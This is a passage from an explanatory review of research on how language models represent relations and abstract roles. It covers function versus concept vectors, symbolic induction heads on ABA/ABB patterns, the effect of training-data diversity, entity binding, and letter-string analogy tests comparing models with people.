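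Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads that do represent a relation in the same way across formats. They used representational similarity analysis to score each head on how well its outputs grouped prompts by relation, regardless of format. The sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs is called a concept vector, a term they had already used in work from 2025.

Concept vectors grouped the prompts mainly by relation, though the similarity within a type of format was still 0.55. This result is partly expected, because the researchers chose the heads for this property. More surprisingly, the two searches ranked almost entirely different heads highest. None of the top five heads for function vectors was among the top five for concept vectors in any of the four models. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two top-50 lists shared only one head. The lists overlapped more further down the rankings. In the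 8B model, the two top-100 lists shared 28 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance among its 1,024 heads.

Patching within a single format might favour heads specific to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues patched average outputs from one format into corrupted prompts of another. This again picked out some of the function-vector heads and none of the top concept-vector heads. Outputs from multiple-choice prompts even helped on open-ended English prompts, where the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. So vectors that point in very different directions can still have a similar effect, presumably because later layers respond to both.

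Transfer in the other direction hardly worked. Outputs from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right multiple-choice answer by at most 0.02, probably because a model also has to find the right word among the options and give its letter. A vector that only encodes "opposite" wouldn't help with that.

### What each vector does to the answer

To compare how well the vectors steer the model, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two of English-to-French translation. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and only 2% to the antonym, "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors from different formats to see which tokens gained the most probability.

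| Examples that the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The pieces "su" and "dou" begin the French words for sweet, *sucré* and *doux*. Answers in the multiple-choice prompts started with the opening bracket. So the function vector carried both the relation and information about how to write the answer, while the concept vector carried mostly the relation. Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the model towards French almost as strongly as those from French prompts. Function vectors therefore seem to contain a general signal for "foreign language" or "translate" rather than one for a particular language.

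A concept vector from English prompts could still have encoded "English antonym". Opiełka and colleagues tested this with ambiguous prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. Given "vivo" (alive), the English concept vector made the model more likely to answer with the Spanish antonym, "muerto". The vector seems to have strengthened the model's tendency to give the opposite, while the rest of the prompt determined the language.

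Antonyms are a favourable case because Opiełka and colleagues tuned the strength of the vectors and the number of heads on antonym prompts. On other relations, concept vectors had smaller and more variable effects, though they were still more consistent across formats than function vectors. The researchers also multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them, so the steering results are better evidence of what information the vectors contain than of how the model uses them on ordinary prompts.

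Concept vectors also did very little when the prompt had no examples, and patching individual concept heads didn't restore performance on corrupted prompts. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen a relation already in the prompt. The model's most abstract representation is therefore not the one that mainly produces its answers. The researchers suggest that concept heads may detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which carry it out, or may belong to a separate backup circuit. Ablating the concept heads and checking whether the function vectors change would help decide between these explanations.

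### When a model has the relation but doesn't apply it

A model given five examples of antonyms has several chances to identify the relation. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on problems with only one example, such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell.

The researchers kept a problem only if the model could name both authors when asked directly, so missing knowledge couldn't explain a wrong answer. They also removed problems that the model still solved when the prompt left out "Jane Austen" or the whole first pair. Otherwise, a model could succeed only because it associates *1984* with Orwell. For each model, they then sampled 500 problems that it solved and 500 that it failed.

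To locate the information a model needs to complete analogies such as "Persuasion" is to "Jane Austen" as "1984" is to what, researchers stopped the final token from attending to one earlier position at a time. Blocking "Persuasion" had little effect, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle to upper layers often changed the answer. This makes sense because tokens in a decoder can't attend to later ones, so of the first pair, only "Jane Austen" can contain the relation between the two. In problems the model got wrong, blocking the linking word "as" in early to middle layers also had a large effect.

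Lee and colleagues next used a method called Patchscopes to translate the vectors into words. They took the vector at "Jane Austen" and substituted it for x in a different prompt, which gave examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "Persuasion is to x". If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as present. They used a similar prompt to test whether a vector contained facts about the entity itself.

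Facts about the entities were about as easy to recover in failed problems as in solved ones, but the relation was much harder to recover in failed ones, both at "Jane Austen" and at "1984". In solved problems, the relation could still be recovered at "1984" up to the upper layers.

A weakness of this test is that the second prompt names *Persuasion*, so the model might work out "author of" from a vector that only identified Jane Austen. But the vectors in failed problems identified the entities equally well, so if that were the explanation, they should have yielded the relation equally often. The difference between solved and failed problems is therefore more informative than the success rate, although some of that difference may come from relations that are harder to put into words.

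### When patching repairs the answer

A model can fail an analogy because it doesn't extract the relation from the first pair, or because it extracts the relation but doesn't apply it to the new item. To tell these apart, Lee and colleagues took problems about authors, composers and official languages that the model had failed, and replaced the first pair in each with one from a solved problem that had the same relation. If the model had failed to extract the relation, a pair that had worked before should help.

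For the problems the model still got wrong, the researchers copied the vector at the second item, such as "Jane Austen", to the position of "as". This makes whatever the model extracted from the pair more directly available to the later part of the prompt.

| Failures repaired | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a better first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| By patching (share of the remaining failures) | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
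| In total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

Patching worked mainly when the vector came from a layer at or before the middle of the model and went into an early layer at the word "as", which left the model enough layers to process it. Lee and colleagues conclude that applying a relation is as much of an obstacle for these models as finding it. They contrast this with earlier research showing that people mostly find it easy to apply a relation once they have noticed it.

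The patching figures are best cases, because Lee and colleagues report the combination of layers that repaired the most answers. The repairs also don't prove that the relation was the useful part of the vector, which also contains information about the author. Copying in a vector from a pair with a different relation would test this. If the "author of" relation is what helps, a vector from "Japan is to Tokyo" shouldn't lead the model to answer "Orwell". Between 38% and 50% of the failures remained after both repairs, so they must have some other cause.

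### Matching two stories

In longer analogies, a solver also has to work out which elements correspond. Lee and colleagues used 360 multiple-choice questions in which the model had to choose the story analogous to a given one. The wrong option shared more of its nouns with the given story than the correct one did. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options, and counted it as solved only if the model chose correctly both times.

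A linear probe on single attention heads could distinguish analogous pairs of stories from pairs with similar words. Its accuracy averaged 82.9% in layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5-14B, where guessing would give 50%. To see whether the model also matched the parts of the stories, Lee and colleagues defined a mutual alignment score. They compared the vectors of all tokens in one story with those of all tokens in the other. Two tokens count as a match only if each is the other's most similar token:

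$$\text{MAS}=\frac{\text{number of mutual best matches}}{\min(m,n)}$$

Here m and n are the numbers of tokens in the two stories. In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". Even if "water" were most similar to "air", the pair wouldn't count if "air" were more similar to another word in the first story. This requirement resembles the one-to-one mapping in Gentner's theory, but the score measures the similarity of individual tokens, not whether the relations between them correspond.

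When the model chose correctly, the original story aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the distractor aligned better in most layers, but the analogous story still had a slight advantage in the middle layers, even though shared nouns should make the distractor easier to match.

This is a correlation, like the converging embeddings that Minegishi and colleagues measured in Gemma. Good alignment may help the model choose, or the model may align two stories better once it has recognised the analogy by other means. Some stories may also be easier both to align and to choose between. A more direct test would be to replace the vector of "air" with that of an unrelated word and check whether the choice changes.

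### Is it the task or the method?

On ABA patterns, the attention heads that drive the answer represent a role that depends little on the specific tokens. For relations such as "opposite", the heads that drive the answer represent the relation mixed with the format of the prompt. These results seem to conflict because many of the heads in both cases are function-vector heads.

The findings conflict partly because Yang and colleagues changed the tokens but kept the same layout, whereas Opiełka and colleagues changed the language and the type of question. The three function-vector heads that mattered in every format also pass a test closer to Yang and colleagues', grouping multiple-choice prompts by relation even though the words differed.

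The task also matters. Yang and colleagues used the same method for patterns, letter strings and words, and the symbolic induction heads for the two relations differed only for words. A pointer to "the first item" works for any tokens, because the answer is already in the prompt. But if the prompt doesn't contain the opposite of "energetic", the model has to use what it has learned about the word and produce the answer in the right language and form. Different relations may need different heads for this.

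But even on the same prompts, Opiełka and colleagues found different heads with patching than with representational similarity analysis. A researcher using only similarity analysis could have concluded that the model produces antonyms through a format-independent concept, which the patching results contradict. Yang and colleagues avoided this mistake by using patching to select heads before examining what those heads represent.

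An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving a model ABA and ABB patterns as both open-ended and multiple-choice questions and comparing the function vectors. If the vectors for role A in the two formats were nearly at right angles, the roles would be at least as tied to format as the relation "opposite", and would have looked more abstract only because the layout never changed. If the vectors stayed similar, the difference would come from the task.

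## What training makes a network learn the rule instead of a shortcut?

Researchers can't easily tell why a pretrained language model represents roles, because many properties of its training text vary at once. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns so they could change one property of the data or the network at a time. Each prompt has five tokens and no separators. In "iac ilege iac ks ixe", the first three tokens are an example of ABA, so the next token should be "ks". After "iac ilege ilege ks ixe", it should be "ixe". The tokens are chosen at random for each prompt. The standard network is the size of GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 heads.

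### The circuit: comparison, then rotation

Three attention heads in the first layer identify the role of the example's third token by comparing it with the two tokens before it. Their patching results, attention patterns and representational similarity match those of the symbol abstraction heads that Yang and colleagues found in pretrained models.

The rest of the circuit is different. Pretrained models use two more kinds of head, one to predict the next role and one to fetch the token that fills it. The network trained from scratch seems to copy both query tokens to the final position and keep them in separate subspaces, or sets of directions, according to their roles. Later layers then rotate these subspaces so that the right token ends up where the output matrix reads it. In simplified form, if a and b are the vectors for the query's first and second tokens, the output matrix receives

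$$o=b\cos\theta+a\sin\theta$$

Under ABB, θ is 0 and o equals b, so the answer is "ixe". Under ABA, θ is 90 degrees and o equals a, so the answer is "ks". The other token is still in the residual stream, but in directions that don't affect the output matrix's result.

Li and Webb trained a linear probe on prompts with one rule to tell which of two fixed query tokens was the answer, then tested it on prompts with the other rule. In this test, a probe that detected the token's role would always pick the wrong token, while one that detected the answer would always pick the right one. The probe always followed the role in the first five layers and the answer in the last five, with the change happening in the two layers between.

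This shows where the network switches from roles to the answer, but not that it does so by rotation. The probes would give similar results if heads in the middle layers fetched the answer from the query. Principal component analysis showed the activations moving along an arc from layer to layer, as they would under a rotation, but this method often makes a gradual change look like an arc. A stronger test would be to rotate the two subspaces by hand in an ABB prompt and check whether the answer changes from "ixe" to "ks".

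### Swapping the role

To measure how far a network relies on roles, Li and Webb swap them. They record the residual stream z at the example's third token in 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. The average for each rule at layer ℓ is the role vector:

$$\hat e_{A,\ell}=\text{mean}_{\text{ABA}}(z_\ell),\qquad \hat e_{B,\ell}=\text{mean}_{\text{ABB}}(z_\ell)$$

In a new ABA prompt, they subtract one vector and add the other at the same position, in every layer at once:

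$$z_\ell\leftarrow z_\ell-\hat e_{A,\ell}+\hat e_{B,\ell}$$

For ABB prompts they do the reverse. The flip rate is the share of test prompts on which the network then gives exactly the answer the other rule requires, such as "ixe" for "iac ilege iac ks ixe".

Both averages come from the same tokens, so token-specific effects cancel out in the difference. The same change then has to work on prompts with other tokens. If a network had stored a separate response to each worked example, no single change would work for all of them. Disruption alone also can't explain a high flip rate, because if the swap left the network guessing between the two query tokens, the rate would be about 50%.

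One weakness is that the additions made at each layer accumulate in the residual stream, so by the later layers the total shift may be larger than any difference between real ABA and ABB prompts. Repeating the swap in a single layer would show whether the result depends on this accumulation.

### Four tests of data diversity

| What varied in training | Flip rate with little diversity | Flip rate with more diversity |
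|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Number of tokens in the vocabulary | 0% with 50 | close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | near 0% when all are tied | 98% when none are |

The networks trained on very few prompts memorized them and failed on new ones, so their low flip rate adds little to what their test accuracy already showed.

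Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens solved new prompts but had a flip rate of only 5%. The small number of possible worked examples may explain this. A hundred tokens can form 9,900 ordered pairs, and each pair gives one ABA and one ABB example, for a total of 19,800. With 2 million training prompts, each example appears about 100 times, so a network could learn the rule for each one as a separate fact. Ordinary test prompts wouldn't expose this, since they seem to draw on the same vocabulary. With 500 tokens there are 499,000 possible examples, each appearing about four times, and with 10,000 tokens most examples never appear.

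The same count complicates the test with ten rules, which also used 100 tokens. If the rules were equally common, each example of a pattern such as ABABA appeared about 20 times, compared with about 100 times in the two-rule data. The extra rules may have helped partly by making each example rarer. The ten patterns were also longer, with five tokens instead of three.

In the last test, Li and Webb tied some tokens to one role during training, so that half of these appeared only as A and half only as B. When all tokens are tied, a network can identify the rule from the third token alone, without comparing it with the first two. Networks trained this way had near-perfect accuracy on ordinary test prompts, as did networks trained with no tied tokens. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that the A tokens appeared as B and the B tokens as A. With a vocabulary of 100, the networks trained with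 all tokens tied failed, while those trained with none tied still solved the prompts.

Networks with much larger vocabularies passed the reversed test even when every token was tied to a role. This is probably because the shortcut requires learning a role for each of thousands of tokens, while the same procedure for comparing two tokens works with a vocabulary of any size.

The reversed test is better evidence here than the flip rate. Li and Webb measured the biased networks' flip rate on reversed prompts, where the most biased networks were already failing, so the two results aren't independent. In principle, a network using a shortcut could also pass the swap test. If every token has a fixed role, the two role vectors come from tokens that differ in kind as well as in role, and a network that only recognised A tokens and B tokens might respond to the difference in kind.

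The 98% for unbiased networks is also hard to reconcile with the 5% in the vocabulary test, because Li and Webb's training curves for the bias test come from networks with 100 tokens too. The bias test used 5 million training prompts instead of 2 million, but it isn't clear that this explains such a large gap.

### A late change to the rule

Li and Webb took most of these measurements when a network first reached 95% accuracy. When they kept training the networks with 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. With 50 tokens, it was still 0% when accuracy levelled off, and it rose after about 6.5 times as many steps.

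This resembles grokking, except that accuracy on new problems was high all along instead of jumping late, and only the intervention revealed a change. The cause may also differ, because weight decay removed the memorized solution in modular addition, but Li and Webb trained without it. They mention a pressure towards a more compressed solution but don't show where it comes from.

A smaller network, with two layers and about half a million parameters instead of 86 million, skipped the early phase. Its flip rate was already 96% when its accuracy levelled off, although it took longer to reach that point than the large network took to solve the task. Li and Webb think it was too small to learn the shortcut. Limited storage may not fully explain this, since 50 tokens allow only 4,900 worked examples, which half a million parameters should be able to store.

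Al-Saeedi and Harma, in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, also found that two layers are enough to learn an abstract template. *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?* proves that attention-only transformers can memorize sequences with one layer but need at least two to match them to templates. A third layer may be necessary when the prompt itself has to show which answer belongs to which template.

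A network may keep its early solution after it learns the rule. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to trace a value through a chain of variables. It first relied on heuristics tied to particular lines of the program, then kept them and built a general mechanism on top. A high flip rate late in training could occur whether the network kept its early solution or replaced it.

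### Why varied data can favour the rule

A mathematical result for a simpler task suggests how diversity has this effect. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) considers sequences in which a trigger token appears twice and the network must repeat whatever followed it the first time. In training, ℓ filler tokens come before the first trigger, and another ℓ come between the token to be repeated and the second trigger. If ℓ is 3, the second trigger is always at position 9 and the answer at position 5. The network can learn "from position 9, copy position 5", or it can learn an induction head. Both solutions are always right as long as the two gaps are equal.

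Kawata and colleagues analyse the first training steps of a one-layer transformer whose input at each position also includes the previous token. Every training sequence strengthens the induction head, but a link between two positions grows stronger only when a sequence has the matching length. If q_ℓ is the share of sequences with gap ℓ, the strength of the strongest positional link relative to the induction head depends on

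$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\,(q_\ell/\ell)}{\sum_\ell\,(q_\ell/\ell)}$$

R is 1 if all the gaps are 3, and about 0.27 if gaps from 3 to 8 are equally common. Kawata and colleagues prove that the network handles unequal gaps when R is low enough and fails on some of them when R is too high. In their experiments, a three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same change, but more gradually.

Something similar could explain the results for ABA and ABB. Training on any prompt strengthens the comparison of the third token with the others, while a memorized example is strengthened only when that example is repeated. But variety favours the rule only when it weakens the shortcut more than the rule. In the theorem, the limit on R shrinks as the number of different trigger tokens grows, because the induction head has to learn each trigger separately and the training signal is split among them.

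### A network without attention

Using a vocabulary of 10,000, Li and Webb also tested whether learning the rule depends on features of the transformer that seem suited to it. One altered network had separate feed-forward weights for every position but still shared its attention weights across positions. Another used a single matrix for queries, keys and values. Both reached a flip rate of 100%, like the standard transformer. A third replaced the product of query and key with a small learned network and averaged about 90%, with more variation between runs.

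They then removed attention by training a multilayer perceptron, a stack of feed-forward layers, on the embeddings of all the tokens side by side. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, but needed about 40,000 steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Bias and vocabulary size affected it much as they affected the transformer. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data is the main cause of these mechanisms and that the transformer's architecture isn't necessary for them.

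For the perceptron, a flip rate of 100% shows that some signal distinguishes ABA from ABB regardless of the tokens, and that the network uses it to choose its answer. The flip rate is weaker evidence about what the signal represents, because the perceptron has no separate vector for each position and Li and Webb therefore had to add the difference to its whole hidden vector in every block.

The two-rule task has another limitation, which also applies to the transformer. In this task, "the third token has role A" and "the rule is ABA" are the same fact, so a network could pass the test with a simple two-way switch. To show that a network has a role it can use in several patterns, one could take a role vector from one pair of rules and test whether it flips answers for another pair.

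Li and Webb leave open how the perceptron detects that two tokens are the same. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, show one way to do it with four hidden units. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sums of the numbers in the two tokens' vectors, and let the network compute

$$f=|s_1+s_2|-c\,|s_1-s_2|$$

Each absolute value takes two units, since |u| = max(0, u) + max(0, −u). If the tokens are the same, the second term of f is zero and f is positive. If they are different random vectors, f is negative with probability (2/π) arctan c, or about 94% when c is 10. In Tong and Pehlevan's trained networks, each unit's weights for the first token became nearly parallel to its weights for the second, or pointed in the opposite direction, as this solution requires. The perceptron trained on ABA and ABB could compare the third token with the first in the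 same way, and inspecting its weights would show whether it does.

Tong and Pehlevan also found that the same data can produce different solutions. In what they call rich training, the hidden representations change a lot, and the theory predicts about 97% accuracy on new symbols after training on only five. In lazy training, the representations hardly change, and the network needs many more symbols, up to a number that grows with the square of the length of the symbols' vectors. But on a task with real photographs, the most richly trained network did worst, possibly because it overfitted.

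### Tokens that never appeared in training

Ordinary tests use tokens the network saw in training, so they don't show whether it can apply a rule to new ones. *When Can Transformers Reason with Abstract Symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) studies this with template tasks. A template such as αβα has placeholders that any tokens can fill, and each template has a label, for example +1 for αβα and −1 for αββ. The network trains on sequences made from one set of tokens and must then label sequences made from others.

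They prove that a transformer can learn any such task if its training data is large and varied enough. Let D be 1 divided by the highest probability that any particular token fills one of a template's placeholders. If two placeholders draw evenly on V tokens, that probability is 2/V, so D is V/2. With n training samples, the difference between the network's output and the right label is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{C}{\sqrt{D}}$$

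with probability at least 1 − δ − e^{−cn}, where c and C are constants that depend on the task and on certain settings. More samples reduce only the first term. A larger vocabulary is necessary to reduce the second, which fits the finding that 2 million prompts weren't enough when they used only 50 tokens. The theorem can't predict where the change should happen, however. It describes an infinitely wide one-layer transformer in which only the last layer learns, and it concerns numerical labels instead of next tokens.

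The proof relies on the fact that attention compares the tokens of a sequence with one another. If 1 marks each pair of positions that hold the same token, then ABA and ABB give

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

These tables stay the same when different tokens fill the pattern, so a network that uses them can treat an unseen token like a familiar one.

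Boix-Adserà and colleagues also prove that a multilayer perceptron can't generalize this way, however much data it trains on. Their perceptron has a separate input for each token at each position, and the inputs for unseen tokens are always zero in training. Nothing in training distinguishes these tokens from one another, so the network's output, averaged over random starting weights, is the same for any sequence made from them.

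The perceptron trained on ABA and ABB doesn't contradict this, because it receives embeddings. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, point out that the proof doesn't apply when the tokens first pass through an embedding layer. They trained a perceptron with an embedding layer to tell same from different on half of a set of symbols and tested it on the other half. It did much better than chance once the set contained about 512 symbols, and was nearly perfect beyond 4,096.

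Even for transformers, some template tasks are hard when the answer is a token. Boix-Adserà and colleagues considered the simplest one, where the network must repeat its only input token. They prove that if the embeddings are very large, early training doesn't reduce the error on unseen tokens. They therefore added two trainable numbers, a and b, to each attention head:

$$W_KW_Q^{T}+aI\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_VW_O^{T}+bI$$

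Here I is the identity matrix. The number a makes it easier for the head to attend to identical tokens, and b makes it easier to copy a token unchanged, which removes the problem with unseen tokens. On several template tasks, these changes reduced the data needed by about a factor of ten. They added only 288 parameters to GPT-2's 117 million and slightly improved its predictions of Wikipedia text.

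Architecture can affect how much data a network needs. Li and Webb compared their altered transformers only using 10,000 tokens and 5 million prompts, where the standard transformer had no difficulty. Differences between the designs might be larger with less varied data.

### Binding an entity to its attribute

Li and Webb found some of the same effects in a second task. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network must answer "tall", so it has to keep track of which attribute belongs to whom. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, had found that pretrained models do this with binding identifiers, which are vectors that mark the members of a pair as belonging together. If e is the entity and a the attribute in pair number k, their representations are approximately

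$$f_E(e)+b_E(k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

where b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the identifiers for that pair. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on prompts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Swapping the identifiers of the two countries lowered the model's accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%, because it now gave each person the other's city. Swapping those of the two people had the same effect. When they made both swaps at once, accuracy returned to at least 97%. This is strong evidence for the account, because two swaps of a label should cancel out, whereas two sources of damage should not.

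Li and Webb swapped the identifier at the query in their own networks. They computed the vectors from half of the entities and tested them on the other half. The transformer and a perceptron both had a flip rate of 100%. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with every larger vocabulary. When each token was always an entity or always an attribute in training, the flip rate fell to 44%, a smaller effect than in the ABA task. That may be because knowing that "Bob" is an entity doesn't reveal which attribute is Bob's.

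With two pairs, an identifier only has to distinguish the first pair from the second. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), pretrained models had to keep track of 20 groups of entities. A group's position in the list determined the answer for groups at the beginning or end, but accounted for only about 20% of the models' behaviour in the middle, where they relied more on the word in the question or on a direct pointer to the answer.

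## Do behavioural tests show that language models have the rule?

Outside researchers can't patch the activations of commercial models such as GPT-4. They can only change the problem so that a rule still works and a shortcut fails, as in the reversed-role test for small networks. Researchers have done this mostly with letter strings, in a dispute that began in 2023.

### GPT-3 against students

Webb and colleagues compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3's odds of solving a letter-string problem were 1.76 times those of 57 students. If the students had got half the problems right, GPT-3 would have got about 64% right. It also did better on digit matrices, three-by-three grids of digits with one cell missing. Webb and colleagues invented that task for the study, so GPT-3 couldn't have seen it in training. The students were clearly better only at judging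 which of two stories shared the causal structure of a third.

GPT-3 and the students also tended to find the same types of letter-string problems hard, with a correlation of 0.7 between their accuracies across problem types. Webb and colleagues took such similarities as signs of a human-like process, but left open how GPT-3 arrived at its answers.

### Unfamiliar alphabets

The ordinary alphabet is common in training data, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiarity with it. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore put a scrambled alphabet (x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, ...) at the top of each prompt. They also used larger steps between letters. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every type of problem.

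Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested this more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They created 28 alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar.

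People's accuracy also fell sharply, to 36%, when the target string differed in form from the example, for instance by running backwards. GPT-3 got 33% of these problems right. The people surely understood "next letter", so low accuracy alone is weak evidence that a solver lacks a rule. The models' sensitivity to the alphabet is better evidence, because the rule is the same in any alphabet.

Other irrelevant changes had similar effects. Moving the empty cell of a digit matrix away from the bottom right corner cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. On story analogies, GPT-4 was right 18 times out of 18 when the correct story came first, but 13 times out of 18 when it came second. People got 78% right in either order.

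### Was the problem only counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that scrambled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. They argued that the solver has to count to convert letters into positions, and that language models count badly. They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

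One of their problems is "qahv → qahm, kwbf → ?". In the scrambled alphabet, v, g and m are consecutive, so the last letter moves two places. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the letters' positions, found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to 17, and applied the same step to f. This gave the right answer, kwbt.

GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code. Without code, its accuracy was 21.7%, and the version that could run code scored 22.5% when Webb and colleagues told it not to. GPT-4 did better without code when it could write out its reasoning, but still scored well below people. It also did badly when asked directly how far apart two letters were, answering correctly 10.8% of the time for distances from −2 to 2.

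Lewis and Mitchell object that these problems don't require positions. To solve "bfzt → bfzn, pdic → ?", one only has to see that n comes right after t in the new alphabet, and then find the letter that comes right after c. Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of the letter-string domain. GPT-4 also seemed to know the order of the new alphabets, since in Lewis and Mitchell's checks it always named the next letter correctly and named the previous one correctly at least 97% of the time.

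Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by converting them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did this without being told to.

The two results on GPT-4's knowledge of the alphabet are compatible because they concern different abilities. Naming the next letter means applying a known step, while finding the distance between two letters means working out the step. An analogy requires both, and in the algorithm that Hellwig and colleagues propose for their small network, working out the step is the third of four stages. Difficulty in working out the step is therefore hard to separate from analogical reasoning, which is a problem for the counting reply. But the code experiment shows that GPT-4 could decide which letters to compare and what to do with the result.

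### Children, adults and four models

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave short letter-string problems to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models that are now old. Each problem appeared in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. The table shows the share of correct answers.

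| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the models did better than the children with the Latin alphabet (Claude 3.5 only slightly), and all four did worse with symbols. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the models saw Greek letters as words such as "alpha" and received a worked example that people didn't. More importantly, Stevenson and colleagues limited the models' answers to ten tokens, which left no room to write out steps.

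Stevenson and colleagues tested each rule separately to find out what went wrong. All the models could repeat a letter in any alphabet, which doesn't require knowing the order of the letters. With symbols, they had trouble moving back one place or forward two. The researchers conclude that the models can't build a representation of a new alphabet from the list in the prompt.

Claude 3.5's results are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. When asked directly which symbol came before or after another, it did about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its accuracy on analogies fell from 68% to 46%. It could evidently read the order but sometimes failed to use it in an analogy. The small network of Hellwig and colleagues handles new alphabets, so the transformer architecture does not prevent a model from doing so.

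The models also made different errors from people. In "de → dff, gh → ?", the expected answer is gii, but copying the change literally produces gff. Neither adults nor children gave such literal answers, while the models did on 5% to 21% of all problems.

### The position in late 2026

The strongest current models no longer have this weakness. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five models on six types of scrambled-alphabet problem. Each model configuration received 600 problems in which the relevant letters were one place apart and 600 in which they were two places apart. GPT-5.4 ran at its high reasoning-effort setting and the others at their providers' defaults.

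| Model | One place | Two places | Weakest type at two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.17% | 97.33% | Extend the sequence (93%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% | Fix the sequence (48%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% | Sort (30%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% | Fix the sequence (3%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% | Fix the sequence (7%) |

GPT-5.4 made 21 mistakes in 1,200 problems. Four of the five models did better on the two-place problems than the people Webb and colleagues tested, who got 51.5% right. GLM-5.3 was half as accurate when the distance doubled.

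Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet, the one Hodel and West published in 2023, so it may have been in current models' training data. Webb and colleagues checked for this with GPT-4 by giving the code version a second, new alphabet, and found almost the same accuracy. Repeating that check on GPT-5.4 would be easy. Exposure can't be the whole explanation, though, because GLM-5.3 did badly even though its training data could have included the same alphabet.

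### What written reasoning changes

A transformer computes each token in a fixed number of layers. If it must answer immediately, it has to find the change and apply it within those layers. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can put an intermediate result in the text, which then becomes part of the input for later tokens.

For "qahv → qahm, kwbf → ?", a model could write "v, g, m" to find that the step is two places, and then "f, z, t" to apply it. Each of these tokens is much easier to produce than the whole answer. The prompt lists the alphabet, so once the model has written f, an induction head can find the earlier f and copy the z that follows it, then get from z to t the same way. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.4 works this way. This mechanism would also help explain why moving backwards was hard for Stevenson and colleagues' models, since induction heads only copy what comes after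 a match.

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites related evidence from two earlier studies, in which explicit reasoning reliably made models count letters correctly, while using larger models or fine-tuning them did not. But written reasoning isn't always reliable, as GPT-4's modest gain shows. The amount of reasoning mattered for GPT-5.4, which got 89.33% of the one-place problems right at low effort, ten percentage points less than at high effort.

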